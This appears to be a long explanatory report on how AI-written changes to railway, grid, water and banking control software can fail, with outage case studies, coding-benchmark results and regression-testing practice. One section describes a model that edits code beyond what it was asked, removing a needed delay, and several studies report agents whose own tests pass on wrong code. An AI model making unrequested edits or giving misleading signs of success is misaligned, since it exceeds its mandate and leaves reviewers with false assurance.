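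When a train stops between stations, passengers may need medical help, or lose patience and climb down onto the track, where another train or an electrified rail could kill them. To get people moving again, staff often have to authorise trains by telephone, radio or written form. Trains then run with fewer automatic checks, so a misheard instruction or a wrong location is more dangerous than usual.

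On 20 October 2017, Cambrian signallers and drivers worked under such procedures until 15:50. Technicians restarted the computers several times, then cleared the database, re-entered all the restrictions by hand and ran a test train to confirm them. They had no instructions about which records to save first, and they lost the data that could have confirmed the cause. RAIB therefore recommended a procedure for preserving such records during repairs.

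RAIB also warned that frequent restarts made the railway depend too heavily on its signallers. Every restart on the Cambrian lines erased the temporary restrictions, and reloading them could fail. An AI-written change that caused needless restarts would make that failure more likely, but it might look safe in a test that counted only wrong-side failures.

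## How an error in electricity or water control spreads

Like a payment system, a power grid cannot be stopped safely, because a blackout is the harm its operators are trying to prevent. At best, they can cut power to some customers to avoid a larger blackout. Automatic equipment often has to do this in a fraction of a second, before anyone in a control room can react.

### Keeping supply and demand in balance

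A grid stores very little electricity in its wires, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Most large power stations use heavy rotating machines that turn in step with one another. These produce alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If customers use more power than the stations supply, the machines lose some of their rotational energy and slow down, and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. A large deviation can damage turbines.

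The power shortfall and the energy stored in the rotating machines determine how fast the frequency starts to fall. On a 50 Hz grid, the initial fall in hertz per second is 50 × shortfall ÷ (2 × stored energy). Suppose the machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds and a 1,000-megawatt (MW) power station fails. The frequency starts to fall at 0.125 Hz per second. If it kept falling at this rate, it would reach 48.8 Hz in less than ten seconds. Wind and solar farms usually connect through electronics and contribute little stored energy, so a grid that relies on them has less time to respond.

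Grid operators pay some power stations, batteries and large customers to stand ready to make up a sudden loss of supply. If this reserve is too small, relays disconnect whole districts as a last resort. In Great Britain the disconnections have nine stages, the first triggered when the grid's frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, and can remove up to 60 per cent of demand. Without them the whole grid might black out, and restoring it can take days.

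Each power line also has its own limit. Suppose three identical lines feed a city and each can carry 100 MW. If each carries 60 MW and one fails, its load shifts at once to the other two, which then carry 90 MW each. If a second line fails, the last one has to carry 180 MW and soon fails too. Operators call such a series of failures a cascade. To prevent one, they run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or power station. After such a loss, they have to reduce the load on the remaining lines before anything else fails. In 2003, North American rules required them to do this within 30 minutes.

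### From relay to control room

The fastest control happens at the equipment itself, where a protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the measurement crosses a set limit. If the limit is too lax, a short circuit can burn equipment or injure people. If it is too strict, the relay disconnects healthy equipment, perhaps just when the grid needs it most. Both errors do harm on a grid, whereas on a railway the second would usually be a right-side failure.

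A wrong setting can go unnoticed for years because it has no effect until the grid is in trouble. In August 2019, one incorrect setting caused a Scottish network company to cut off 22 MW of demand when the frequency reached 48.8 Hz, although the rules did not require this until 48.5 Hz. An AI-written change that put a wrong limit into a template for hundreds of relays could make them all disconnect at the same moment.

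PLCs and similar controllers run individual machines, such as a turbine's fuel valves or a transformer's cooling fans. An error in one controller can stop its machine or push it beyond its safe limits. At the next layer, a substation computer collects readings from many relays and controllers and passes on commands from the control room. If a change swaps two addresses in its configuration, a command to open one breaker may open another, or the operator's screen may show a live line as dead. Maintenance staff who trusted that screen could be killed, although they should also test the line before touching it.

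The energy management system at the top combines readings from the whole network. One of its programs, the state estimator, compares these readings with a model of the network to calculate the flow on every line. Another program uses the result to predict which lines would overload if another line or power station failed. An error in either program does not itself cut off power, so operators may see no sign of trouble and may not know that the next failure would start a cascade.

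### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) sorts the causes into four groups. FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio where the blackout began, did not understand how weak its network around Cleveland and Akron was. Its operators did not notice that the network was deteriorating that afternoon. It had let trees grow too close to its lines. The organisations responsible for overseeing the regional grid failed to give FirstEnergy effective help.

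One of these organisations, MISO, lost its own warning tools first. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced unreliable results because it still treated a disconnected line as in service. An analyst turned off the program's automatic runs, which took place every five minutes, while he looked for the problem. He corrected the line's status but forgot to turn the runs back on before going to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the program failed again because it was not linked to the status of another line, which had been out since 14:02. That line's failure had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network, but the missing data link kept MISO's tools from working fully until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

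FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, apparently while processing a single alarm. New data piled up and overflowed the memory set aside for it. At 14:41 the main server failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm process, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The standby server on the Cambrian lines had similarly taken on a fault by copying a corrupted entry.

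An automatic alert told FirstEnergy's computer staff that the servers had failed, and they restarted the main server by 15:08. Their checks showed all the expected processes running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. But the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not ask the control room whether they were working. The operators did not know the alarms had failed. The system had no alarm for that failure, and operators who hear no alarm normally assume that nothing has changed.

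At 15:05 a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Two more lines failed in the same way at 15:32 and 15:41. The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, telephoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 and 15:19 about an earlier brief interruption on the third line, but FirstEnergy's operator saw no alarm and replied that there was no problem. A nuclear power station also called about voltage swings. An operator told the computer staff "I think we've got something seriously sick" only at 15:42, after all three lines had failed.

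By then, power was moving onto smaller lines, which overheated and sagged into objects below them. As these smaller lines failed, more load moved onto the remaining large lines. At 16:05:57 a relay on one of these, the Sammis-Star line, measured a high current and a low voltage, a combination that normally indicates a short circuit. The line was only overloaded, but the relay disconnected it. The Task Force considers this the point where a local problem became a cascade. Within about six minutes, parts of the north-eastern grid had separated from the rest.

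The alarm fault left operators less time to respond. It did not cause any of the three tree contacts, and all three lines were within their emergency ratings when they failed. Data collection also continued, and FirstEnergy's system kept sending accurate readings to MISO and neighbouring companies. The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have averted the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, and less than 3 per cent of the 61,800 MW in the area that the blackout eventually affected.

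Working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to make this cut, but they might not have made it. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for disconnecting customers in such a case and few breakers that could disconnect them remotely. Its operators had no simulator training for emergencies and did not routinely calculate what the next failure would do. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but even then the operators disconnected nobody. The software fault made the blackout much more likely, but better tree-cutting or an automatic disconnection scheme might have prevented it even with the alarms frozen.

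FirstEnergy had last made a major update to the system in 1998 and had already decided to replace it. The alarm program had failed before, though never in this way. An AI-written change to such a program could introduce a similar stall, and a test that sent alarms one at a time might not reveal the fault. A recovery test would also have to check that a new alarm reached the operator's screen, because in 2003 a list of running processes had wrongly made the system appear to be working.

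### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, as it does after many storms, but a series of generators then disconnected. The sequence below comes from the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the energy regulator.

| Event | Approximate loss in MW | Running total in MW |
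|---|---|---|
| Small generators react to the voltage disturbance | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea 1 wind farm cuts its output | 737 | 890 |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford power station stops | 244 | 1,130 |
| Small generators react to the rapid fall in frequency | 350–430 | 1,500 |
| Unexplained change in supply or demand | 100 | 1,600 |
| First gas turbine at Little Barford stops | 210 | 1,800 |
| More small generators disconnect at 49 Hz | 200 | 2,000 |

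The first three losses happened within about one second. The grid operator held enough reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single loss it expected. The reserve halted the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, and the frequency had begun to recover when the gas turbine stopped about a minute after the lightning. The frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays disconnected 1.15 million customers. It returned to 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

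Control software caused the largest single loss. After the lightning, the controllers of Hornsea's offshore turbines reacted wrongly to changes in voltage, and two of the wind farm's three sections shut down. The operator, Ørsted, and the manufacturer already knew of a weakness in the voltage control and had scheduled a software update for the following week. Their simulations had shown problems only at the full output of 1,200 MW, which the unfinished wind farm had not reached, but the failure happened at 799 MW. Ørsted installed the update the day after the failure.

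The simulation had revealed a real defect but overestimated the threshold at which it would occur, so the update did not seem urgent. Ofgem also criticised the grid operator for relying heavily on the Hornsea wind farm's own certification that it met the technical rules. Neither the lightning nor Hornsea's loss of output would have cut off customers on its own, because the reserve was larger than that loss.

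A small generator should stop if a fault isolates its part of the local network, because it may otherwise keep wires live that repair crews believe are dead. Many older relays treat a frequency change faster than 0.125 Hz per second as a sign of isolation. On 9 August the whole country's frequency fell faster than that, and the relays disconnected generators that were not isolated, which made the national shortage worse. In total, small generators may have accounted for more lost power than the two large stations.

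Engineers had known about these settings for years. The rules for generators above 5 MW changed in 2014, but some owners had apparently not updated their settings. Ofgem also received information that some generators may contain manufacturers' settings unknown to both their owners and the local network companies. If a setting is missing from every record, nobody can check it, and a language model updating settings from those records would leave it unchanged.

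Disconnecting customers was also less effective than planned because roughly 550 MW of local generation was lost at the same time, some of it probably inside the districts that had lost power. The relays cut off districts with a net demand of 892 MW, but demand on the transmission system fell by only about 350 MW.

### Trains stranded by a safety update

Rail services suffered particularly badly, although most of the railway never lost power. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) explains that two classes of Siemens-built trains running on alternating current shut down within 200 milliseconds of the frequency falling below 49 Hz. The frequency stayed below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds. Other trains kept running. The applicable standard allows the supply frequency to fall as low as 47 Hz, but a note to it lets trains reduce power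 or disconnect their motors outside the range of 49 to 51 Hz.

Of the 29 trains that shut down, drivers restarted seven, and the other 22 had to wait for a technician with a laptop. Early counts were higher, and the rail regulator's conclusion gives 30 trains that needed a technician, but Ofgem also reports 22. The stranded trains also trapped two others. Passengers had to leave 30 of these 31 trains, and the railway cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part.

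The 22 trains had newer software. Siemens had found that drivers could clear a shutdown by resetting the train's battery supply without knowing what had caused the shutdown. If the cause was a damaged component, restoring power could start a fire or electrocute someone. The new software therefore kept the train shut down after certain causes until a technician had examined it, and Siemens included low supply frequency among those causes.

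Low frequency did not belong on that list. The shutdown probably exists because the train's power converter could otherwise interfere with signalling circuits, and this danger ends when the frequency recovers. The Office of Rail and Road concluded that the trains could have restarted automatically without added risk, and Siemens accepted that a permanent shutdown was wrong in this case. Siemens had also told the regulator that the converters were originally designed to restart by themselves once the frequency rose above 49.5 Hz.

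A damaged component normally affects one train, but every train on the line receives power at the same frequency. A condition that would have delayed one train by an hour therefore stranded 22 at once, with 18 technicians available at first. A test on a single train would have shown it shutting down and waiting for a technician, as the new requirement demanded. Finding the problem required asking what would happen if the whole fleet did this together.

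According to slides by Bialek (2019), the train company stated that the trains should have operated down to 48.5 Hz. If the software had allowed this, the dip to 48.8 Hz would not have stopped them. An AI-written update could repeat this mistake and still meet every written requirement, because the error was in deciding which faults belonged on the list.

### Water control

Water companies usually have more time than grid operators to correct an error. If a town uses 500 cubic metres an hour and its tank holds 3,000, a failed pump leaves six hours before the taps run dry. Staff can use that time to start another pump or open a valve by hand.

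The delay helps only if somebody knows about the fault. Suppose an AI-written change makes a PLC convert a tank's level reading wrongly, so the control room shows the tank as full while it empties. The six hours may pass without anyone acting. A float gauge on the tank, or a low-pressure alarm in the pipes that does not use the same reading, would reveal the error.

Chemical dosing errors are harder to correct. If a program adds too much of a chemical, stopping the pump does not remove what is already in the pipes, so the company may have to flush them and warn its customers. Independent measurements and a physical limit on the dosing pump help protect against overdosing.

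Water systems also need electricity. During the 2019 power cut, two treatment works lost their supply, one of them because of the company's own safety system, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, the regulator and industry. At another company, booster pumps failed to switch automatically to backup power, and pressure dropped for 3,000 customers. Within 30 minutes that number had fallen to about 180. A fault like this can remain hidden while the normal supply works, so engineers need to test any change to the switching logic by disconnecting the mains power.

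## How AI-written changes go wrong

People made the mistakes behind the outages and collisions described so far. Language models make many of the same mistakes, and researchers have recently begun to measure how often, mostly by giving models programming tasks and counting the wrong results. None of the studies below followed a change into a live railway, banking or utility system, so their error rates do not show how often such a system would fail. The rates also go out of date quickly, because newer models do far better than those of 2024 on simple tasks.

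### Behaviour lost in translation

Reconstructed design documents may omit details such as rounding rules. When a COBOL calculation produces more decimal places than the result's field can hold, the program drops the extra digits unless its author added the word ROUNDED. A fee of 0.35 per cent on 1,234 euros comes to 4.319 euros, so the COBOL program charges 4.31. A Java version that rounds to the nearest cent charges 4.32. On ten million such fees a month, about half would rise by a cent, and customers would overpay by about 50,000 euros. Tests with round amounts such as 1,000 euros would miss the difference, because the fee is exactly 3.50 euros in both versions.

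The logic for restarting after a crash is even easier to lose, because it has no effect unless a job crashes. Suppose a COBOL job pays 100,000 salaries and saves its work after every 1,000 payments, recording the payments and its position together. If the computer stops after payment 50,400, the database discards the last 400 payments and the job resumes at payment 50,001. If the Java version saves each payment immediately but still records its position only after every 1,000, it also resumes at payment 50,001 after the same crash, and 400 people receive their salary twice.

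### Misunderstood equipment

A model can write a logically sound program that is wrong for the equipment it controls. Suppose a pump fills a tank until the level reaches four metres. If the level sensor's cable breaks and the reading drops to zero, a simple program keeps pumping until the tank overflows. The program should treat the lost reading as a fault and stop the pump. But a pump that cools a transformer should keep running if its sensor reading is lost. A written request may not mention a broken cable, so the model has to infer which response is safe.

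Mixing up units causes similar errors. A flow limit of 100 litres per second equals 360 cubic metres per hour. If a model enters 100 in a field that expects cubic metres per hour, the program will allow less than a third of the intended flow.

PLCs also run programs in an unusual way, in scans that each read the inputs, run the program and update the outputs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move one place along when a new bit enters. If the row holds 1111 and a 0 enters, the result should be 0111. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a program that put the 0 in the first place, then copied the first place into the second, and so on, which turned the whole row into 0000. The program compiled, meaning it translated into runnable code without errors. A reset two scans later also restored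 the correct outputs, so a check of the final state would have missed the error.

Chen and colleagues gave eight models 301 tasks of this kind and compared each program's outputs with those of a correct program after every scan. Across four ways of using the models, 84 per cent of 9,632 attempts compiled, but only 72 per cent matched the correct program after every scan. Some failures may be harmless, because the comparison also rejected small rounding differences. In a separate analysis of 157 faulty programs, 98 would have passed a check of only the final scan.

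The models failed more often on tasks that needed longer programs. When they wrote the code directly, 87 per cent of attempts succeeded on tasks where the correct program had at most 20 lines, compared with 49 per cent where it had more than 80. The longest correct program in the collection had only 170 lines.

### Programs that run ahead of the machine

A correct sequence of commands can still fail if the program does not wait for the equipment. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper takes longer than usual to close, the lift rises without the part. The program should have waited for a sensor to confirm the grip. This error is hard to find by reading the code, because the commands are in the right order and the wait is usually long enough.

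To find such errors, Kim and colleagues connected AI-written PLC programs to simulated machines whose sensors respond to the program's commands. They tested six models on 100 tasks under varying conditions, for a total of 473 cases. GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of the easy cases, which involve one basic function, but only 25 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. The table shows the results for the hard cases, in per cent. The columns for broken safety rules count only programs that ran, and a program can complete its task and still break a rule.

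| Model | Moving devices: completed | Moving devices: broke a safety rule | Handling parts: completed | Handling parts: broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 65 | 28 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 63 | 22 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 75 | 17 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 73 | 4 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0 | 50 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 38 | 0 | 57 |

The safety rules forbid conflicting outputs, for example, and movement while a required safety condition is missing. In a real plant, other protective equipment might stop the machine before it did harm. The models also had only one attempt, with no tools and no chance to correct their work. However, four published workflows that add checking and repair did not consistently improve GPT-5.5's results.

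Newer models do much better than older ones on easy tasks. GPT-4o completed 8 per cent of the easy cases that involved moving devices, while Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 96 per cent. The gain on the hard cases is much smaller. The hard cases are probably the better guide to utilities, because infrastructure jobs routinely share equipment, as when two pumping schedules use the same valve.

### Unrequested edits and distant breakage

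A model asked to reword one alarm message may also tidy the surrounding code and remove a delay that seems to have no purpose. That delay may prevent a brief voltage dip from raising hundreds of alarms at once. The reviewer expects a change to the message and may check only the new wording.

A change can also cause damage elsewhere even when the model edits only what it was asked to. Suppose a bank wants its statements to show account numbers without leading zeros, and a model changes the function that formats them. If the settlement program uses the same function to find accounts, it may now fail to match some payments, even though nobody opened that program.

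*TensorBench* (2026) measured how often AI agents caused such regressions when they changed a tensor framework, software for calculations on large arrays of numbers. Claude 4.7 broke at least one existing test in 16.1 per cent of its changes, compared with 27.1 per cent for Claude 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's Codex rose from 28.1 per cent in version 5.3 to 36.7 per cent in version 5.4, then fell to 23.6 per cent in version 5.5, although each version completed more tasks than the one before. A company that chooses a model by its success on new tasks could therefore end up with more regressions.

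These figures include only breakage that existing tests detected, so they leave out any damage to untested behaviour. More of the damage could go unnoticed in old control software, which often has few automatic tests.

### How errors build up over many changes

Engineers change an infrastructure program for decades, so one AI-written change often becomes the starting point for the next. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 long maintenance tasks from the histories of real Python projects, each covering an average of 233 days of human development. The models worked through up to 20 rounds of changes per task. Most avoided regressions throughout in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

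The study's conditions were harsher than normal practice, because the agent that wrote the code was not allowed to run any tests. It worked from requirements written by another agent, which read the test results. Models released since March may also do better, because newer models from the same company always scored higher than older ones on the study's overall measure of maintenance.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Ten coding agents had to build 73 software features, each in two to ten stages. Each agent continued from its own code, and nobody told it whether an earlier stage had failed. The agents passed the first stage in 62.7 per cent of runs but delivered a fully working feature in only 28.5 per cent. For the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6 and 49.3 per cent.

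Regressions explain little of this decline, since only 3.3 per cent of the runs that delivered a working feature broke older behaviour. More often, an agent made an early mistake and then built on it. Agents produced the next piece of behaviour correctly in 70.2 per cent of cases after a successful stage, but in only 22.6 per cent after a failed one. In 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

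Some of these later failures might have happened anyway, because a project that is hard at the start may stay hard. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by running each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Across five coding systems and two models, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own changes. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

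The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code had passed all its tests and had not already solved the next task. Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes mainly from errors left in the code rather than from AI-written code being harder to extend. For example, if a water company's display converts tank levels wrongly, and later changes use the converted value to schedule pumps and estimate leaks, the schedule and the estimate will both be wrong even if their own logic is right. Finding the conversion error before those changes begin prevents this.

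### Comparison with human-written changes

An experienced engineer may reject a change that passes its tests. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

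Some changes were rejected over style or the project's conventions. Others did not solve the problem or broke other code, which would matter far more in a control system. The comparison also favours human developers, because they usually revise their work after feedback and the models had one attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the rejection rate may be out of date.

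Outside such experiments, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes proposed by five coding agents. Projects accepted many but closed or left open a substantial share. Common reasons for not merging a fix included failing tests and incomplete work, but also timing and workflow, so an unmerged fix was not always faulty.

AI-written code can mislead a reviewer because a small, neat change may have logic that is harder to follow than it looks. In the SWE-CI tasks that models solved, 15 of the 20 models followed visible conventions such as line length and naming better than the human developers did, and the models' changes were shorter. But all 20 scored worse than the developers on a maintainability index that accounts for how complicated the logic is.

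Safety-critical projects often require code to follow the MISRA rules, which forbid risky or ambiguous uses of the C and C++ languages. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for a short program that complied fully with MISRA C++. None of them produced one. Their programs were 52 to 69 lines long and broke the rules 13 to 67 times each. One program also did not compile.

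This result is weak evidence about today's models, because the study used one prompt and models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which now have successors. The study also had no human-written program for comparison. A standard analysis tool found the violations automatically, and ChatGPT corrected the one that Umer pointed out. Broken coding rules are therefore among the easier AI errors to remove, but the same tool would not detect a wrong speed limit.

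### Errors that two authors share

Some railways have separate teams write two programs for the same task. This safeguard relies on the programs failing independently. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people do. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson then ran a million tests. Most versions were very reliable, but several versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, and separate programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

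Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

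More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Among 71 models, after accounting for accuracy, those from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than those from different developers. A railway that commissions its second program from a different AI company may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

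The study does not measure shared errors in code, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Its comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, perhaps to people too. It does not show whether two models share more errors than two human engineers would.

In a two-channel interlocking, for example, two separate programs must both permit a route before the signal turns green. Suppose each program wrongly permits a route in 1 of every 1,000 unusual situations. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 of every 1,000,000. If the second is wrong in a tenth of the situations where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 1 of every 10,000, which is 100 times as often. An engineer has no good reason to assume their errors are independent if one model writes both programs from the same requirements.

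Shared errors also weaken reviews. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

One of the PLCWorld tasks shows the same problem in control code. A machine had to release a part onto a receiver, whose sensor would then confirm the part's arrival. The AI-written program waited for the confirmation before releasing the part, so the part never moved. The workflow had also generated formal properties (precise statements of what the program must do) and checked the program against them. The program passed this check because the properties contained the same misunderstanding.

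Coding agents' tests of their own work have a similar weakness. In the FeatureArc runs, 73.8 per cent of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but the new behaviour was correct in only 52.7 per cent of those stages. It was correct in 50.4 per cent of all stages, so a developer could learn almost nothing about correctness from a passing test.

A model's checks can still be useful if it writes them separately from the code. Chen and colleagues had a model write tests for PLC programs in a separate session, before the code existed. Their method then generated several programs, repaired those that did not compile and used the tests to choose one. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.6 to 83.3 per cent, although part of the gain came from the repairs and extra attempts. Separate sessions keep mistakes in the code out of the tests, but a mistake in the requirements can still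 end up in both.

### Estimating how many defects escape

A calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose a company makes 1,000 AI-written changes and 1 per cent of them, or 10, contain a serious defect. Reviewers miss 20 per cent of the defects, which leaves 2. If tests miss 10 per cent of these, an average of 0.2 defects reach the live system, or one for every 5,000 changes.

Now suppose the reviewers and the tests rely on the same incomplete requirements, so the tests miss half of the defects that the reviewers missed. Then one defect escapes per 1,000 changes, five times as many as before. All these rates are illustrative.

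| | Independent checks | Checks that share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Defects that reviewers miss | 2 | 2 |
| Share of these that tests also miss | 10% | 50% |
| Escaped defects | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The company might not notice whether its checks share errors if it measured each one separately. Suppose it ran its tests on all 10 defects, including the 8 that reviewers had found. If the checks were independent, the tests would miss 1 of the 10 on average. If the checks shared errors, the tests could catch all 8 that reviewers had found and miss 1 of the other 2. In both cases the company would report that review catches 80 per cent of defects and testing catches 90 per cent.

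To tell the two cases apart, the company has to record which defects each check missed and compare the lists. It also has to record which changes a model drafted. Otherwise, an engineer who traces an outage to one faulty line may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

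## Regression testing and what it can prove

A company that alters or rewrites an old control program usually wants most of the program's behaviour to stay the same. Regression testing checks this by running the changed program on inputs for which engineers already know, or think they know, the right result. A failed test can reveal a defect, but passed tests are weaker evidence that the program works, because it may still fail on an input nobody tried.

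### Choosing what to test

Engineers begin with impact analysis, which lists everything a change could affect. Suppose a water company lengthens its pump codes from four characters to six. The list would include the control program that reads the codes, the alarm screen that displays them and any nightly report that has room for only four characters. Software tools can trace which functions call which others, but they often miss links that run through a shared file or database. For an AI-written change, the analysis should start from the differences between the old and new files, because the model may have edited things the request did not mention.

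The next step is to choose which tests to run. If the whole suite can run automatically overnight, running all of it is safest. Otherwise, engineers can record which lines each test executes and rerun the tests that execute a changed line. This method works poorly for configuration and data. If a change raises one speed limit in a table, the program may execute the same lines as before, so the record does not show which tests depend on that entry. Choosing tests by judgement can also fail. In 2014 the Bank of England tested payments to and from its new CHAPS member, but not the payments between existing members that later failed.

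### Comparing the new system with the old

If an old program has few tests, engineers can create them by running it on a large set of inputs, saving the outputs and requiring the new program to produce the same ones. For the COBOL fee of 0.35 per cent, the inputs should include an amount such as 1,234 euros, for which truncating and rounding give different results. Engineers should also record error messages, the files that the program writes and its behaviour after an interruption. The comparison has to ignore outputs that differ on every run, such as the time of day, but it will miss real errors if it ignores too much.

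In a parallel run, the old and new systems both receive live inputs, but only the old system's results take effect. A bank could send each day's payment instructions to both and compare the two ledgers every evening. Staff must then explain each difference, which may come from a new defect, an old defect that the new program doesn't have, or something harmless such as a different order of lines in a report. If thousands of differences appear every day, staff may start approving them in batches and overlook a serious one.

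Parallel running suits calculations better than machine control. Suppose a new pump controller runs beside the old one, but only the old one is connected to the pump. If the new controller sends its stop command five minutes too late, the tank does not overflow, because the old controller has already stopped the pump. Engineers can see the five-minute difference but not its consequences. To see those, they need a simulated tank that responds to the new controller's commands.

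A program that serves one customer correctly can also fail when 100,000 customers use it at once, because requests queue up and time out, and memory fills. The last step is therefore to test the program at peak load, with the same computers, network and settings that customers will use.

### TSB's migration in April 2018

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, left out part of that last step. It had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computers. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid, partly to move TSB to a new version of Sabadell's banking platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate the new version.

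According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB first aimed to migrate in November 2017, a date it later admitted was based on very little information. In September 2017 it decided to replan, and almost a month before its board approved the new plan, it announced that the migration would take place in early 2018. The work soon fell behind that plan too, and performance testing continued until the day before the board's decision.

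The new platform had two data centres that served customers at the same time, so that key services could continue if one failed. TSB had planned to test both together. In the weeks before the migration, it accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one. SABIS wanted to avoid interrupting cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. TSB's IT staff considered the decision purely technical. They took it informally, without documenting it or referring it to the responsible committee, so nobody looked for ways to reduce the risk.

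The law firm Slaughter and May also investigated the migration in *Independent Review of TSB’s 2018 migration to a new IT platform* (2019), which TSB published. According to Tech Monitor's summary of the review, TSB had no separate environment for performance tests and kept one of the two data centres for live use. When internet banking failed its tests at the original target load, the bank lowered the target.

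TSB's board considered a 972-page memo on 18 April and gave the final approvals over the following days. A detailed test report had noted that the digital banking tests did not cover both data centres together, but the shorter memo on the test results did not point this out. According to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, Paul Pester, then TSB's chief executive, later said that he and the board had not known this.

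TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived correctly and the underlying payment systems worked, but many customers could not reach their accounts. Configuration errors in the two data centres interrupted sessions in the mobile app and internet banking. Telephone banking also failed, and technical problems affected all 550 branches. More worried customers then contacted the bank than some of its services could handle. TSB greatly improved some digital services within three days, but other problems lasted for months. It could not realistically return to Lloyds' platform once it had moved the data.

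According to Tech Monitor, Slaughter and May concluded that testing just one of TSB's two data centres made it impossible to find the configuration errors in advance. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded only that TSB had lost an opportunity to find some of them. The regulator's wording is safer, because a test of both centres might still have missed some errors, and capacity and coding problems also contributed to the failure. The configuration errors would have occurred even if AI had written flawless code.

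In a 2018 report for TSB quoted by Computer Weekly, IBM described a more gradual approach. In a similar project, IBM had helped a financial organisation run several trial migrations, reverse them and correct the problems. The organisation then opened the new platform to small groups before its full launch.

The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB £18.9 million, and the Financial Conduct Authority (2022), in its *Final Notice*, fined it £29.75 million. In a separate notice, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620.

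### Deciding which output is right

Every test needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether the output is right. An oracle is hard to find for the closing balances of a hundred banks or the braking curve of a train, because nobody knows the correct result in advance. Engineers can write a second program to compare results, work out a few cases by hand, or check a rule that every correct result must satisfy. In a payment system, for example, total debits must equal total credits. This rule works for any number of payments, but it cannot detect a payment to the wrong account, because the totals still match.

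The old program is often the easiest oracle to obtain, but it is unreliable where it has bugs. Suppose an old billing program fails to charge for 29 February. A new program that charges correctly will fail the comparison, while one that repeats the mistake will pass. Engineers sometimes keep a harmless old mistake during a migration because other programs may depend on it, then correct it later as a separate change. They need to record this decision, or the mistake may become a permanent requirement by default.

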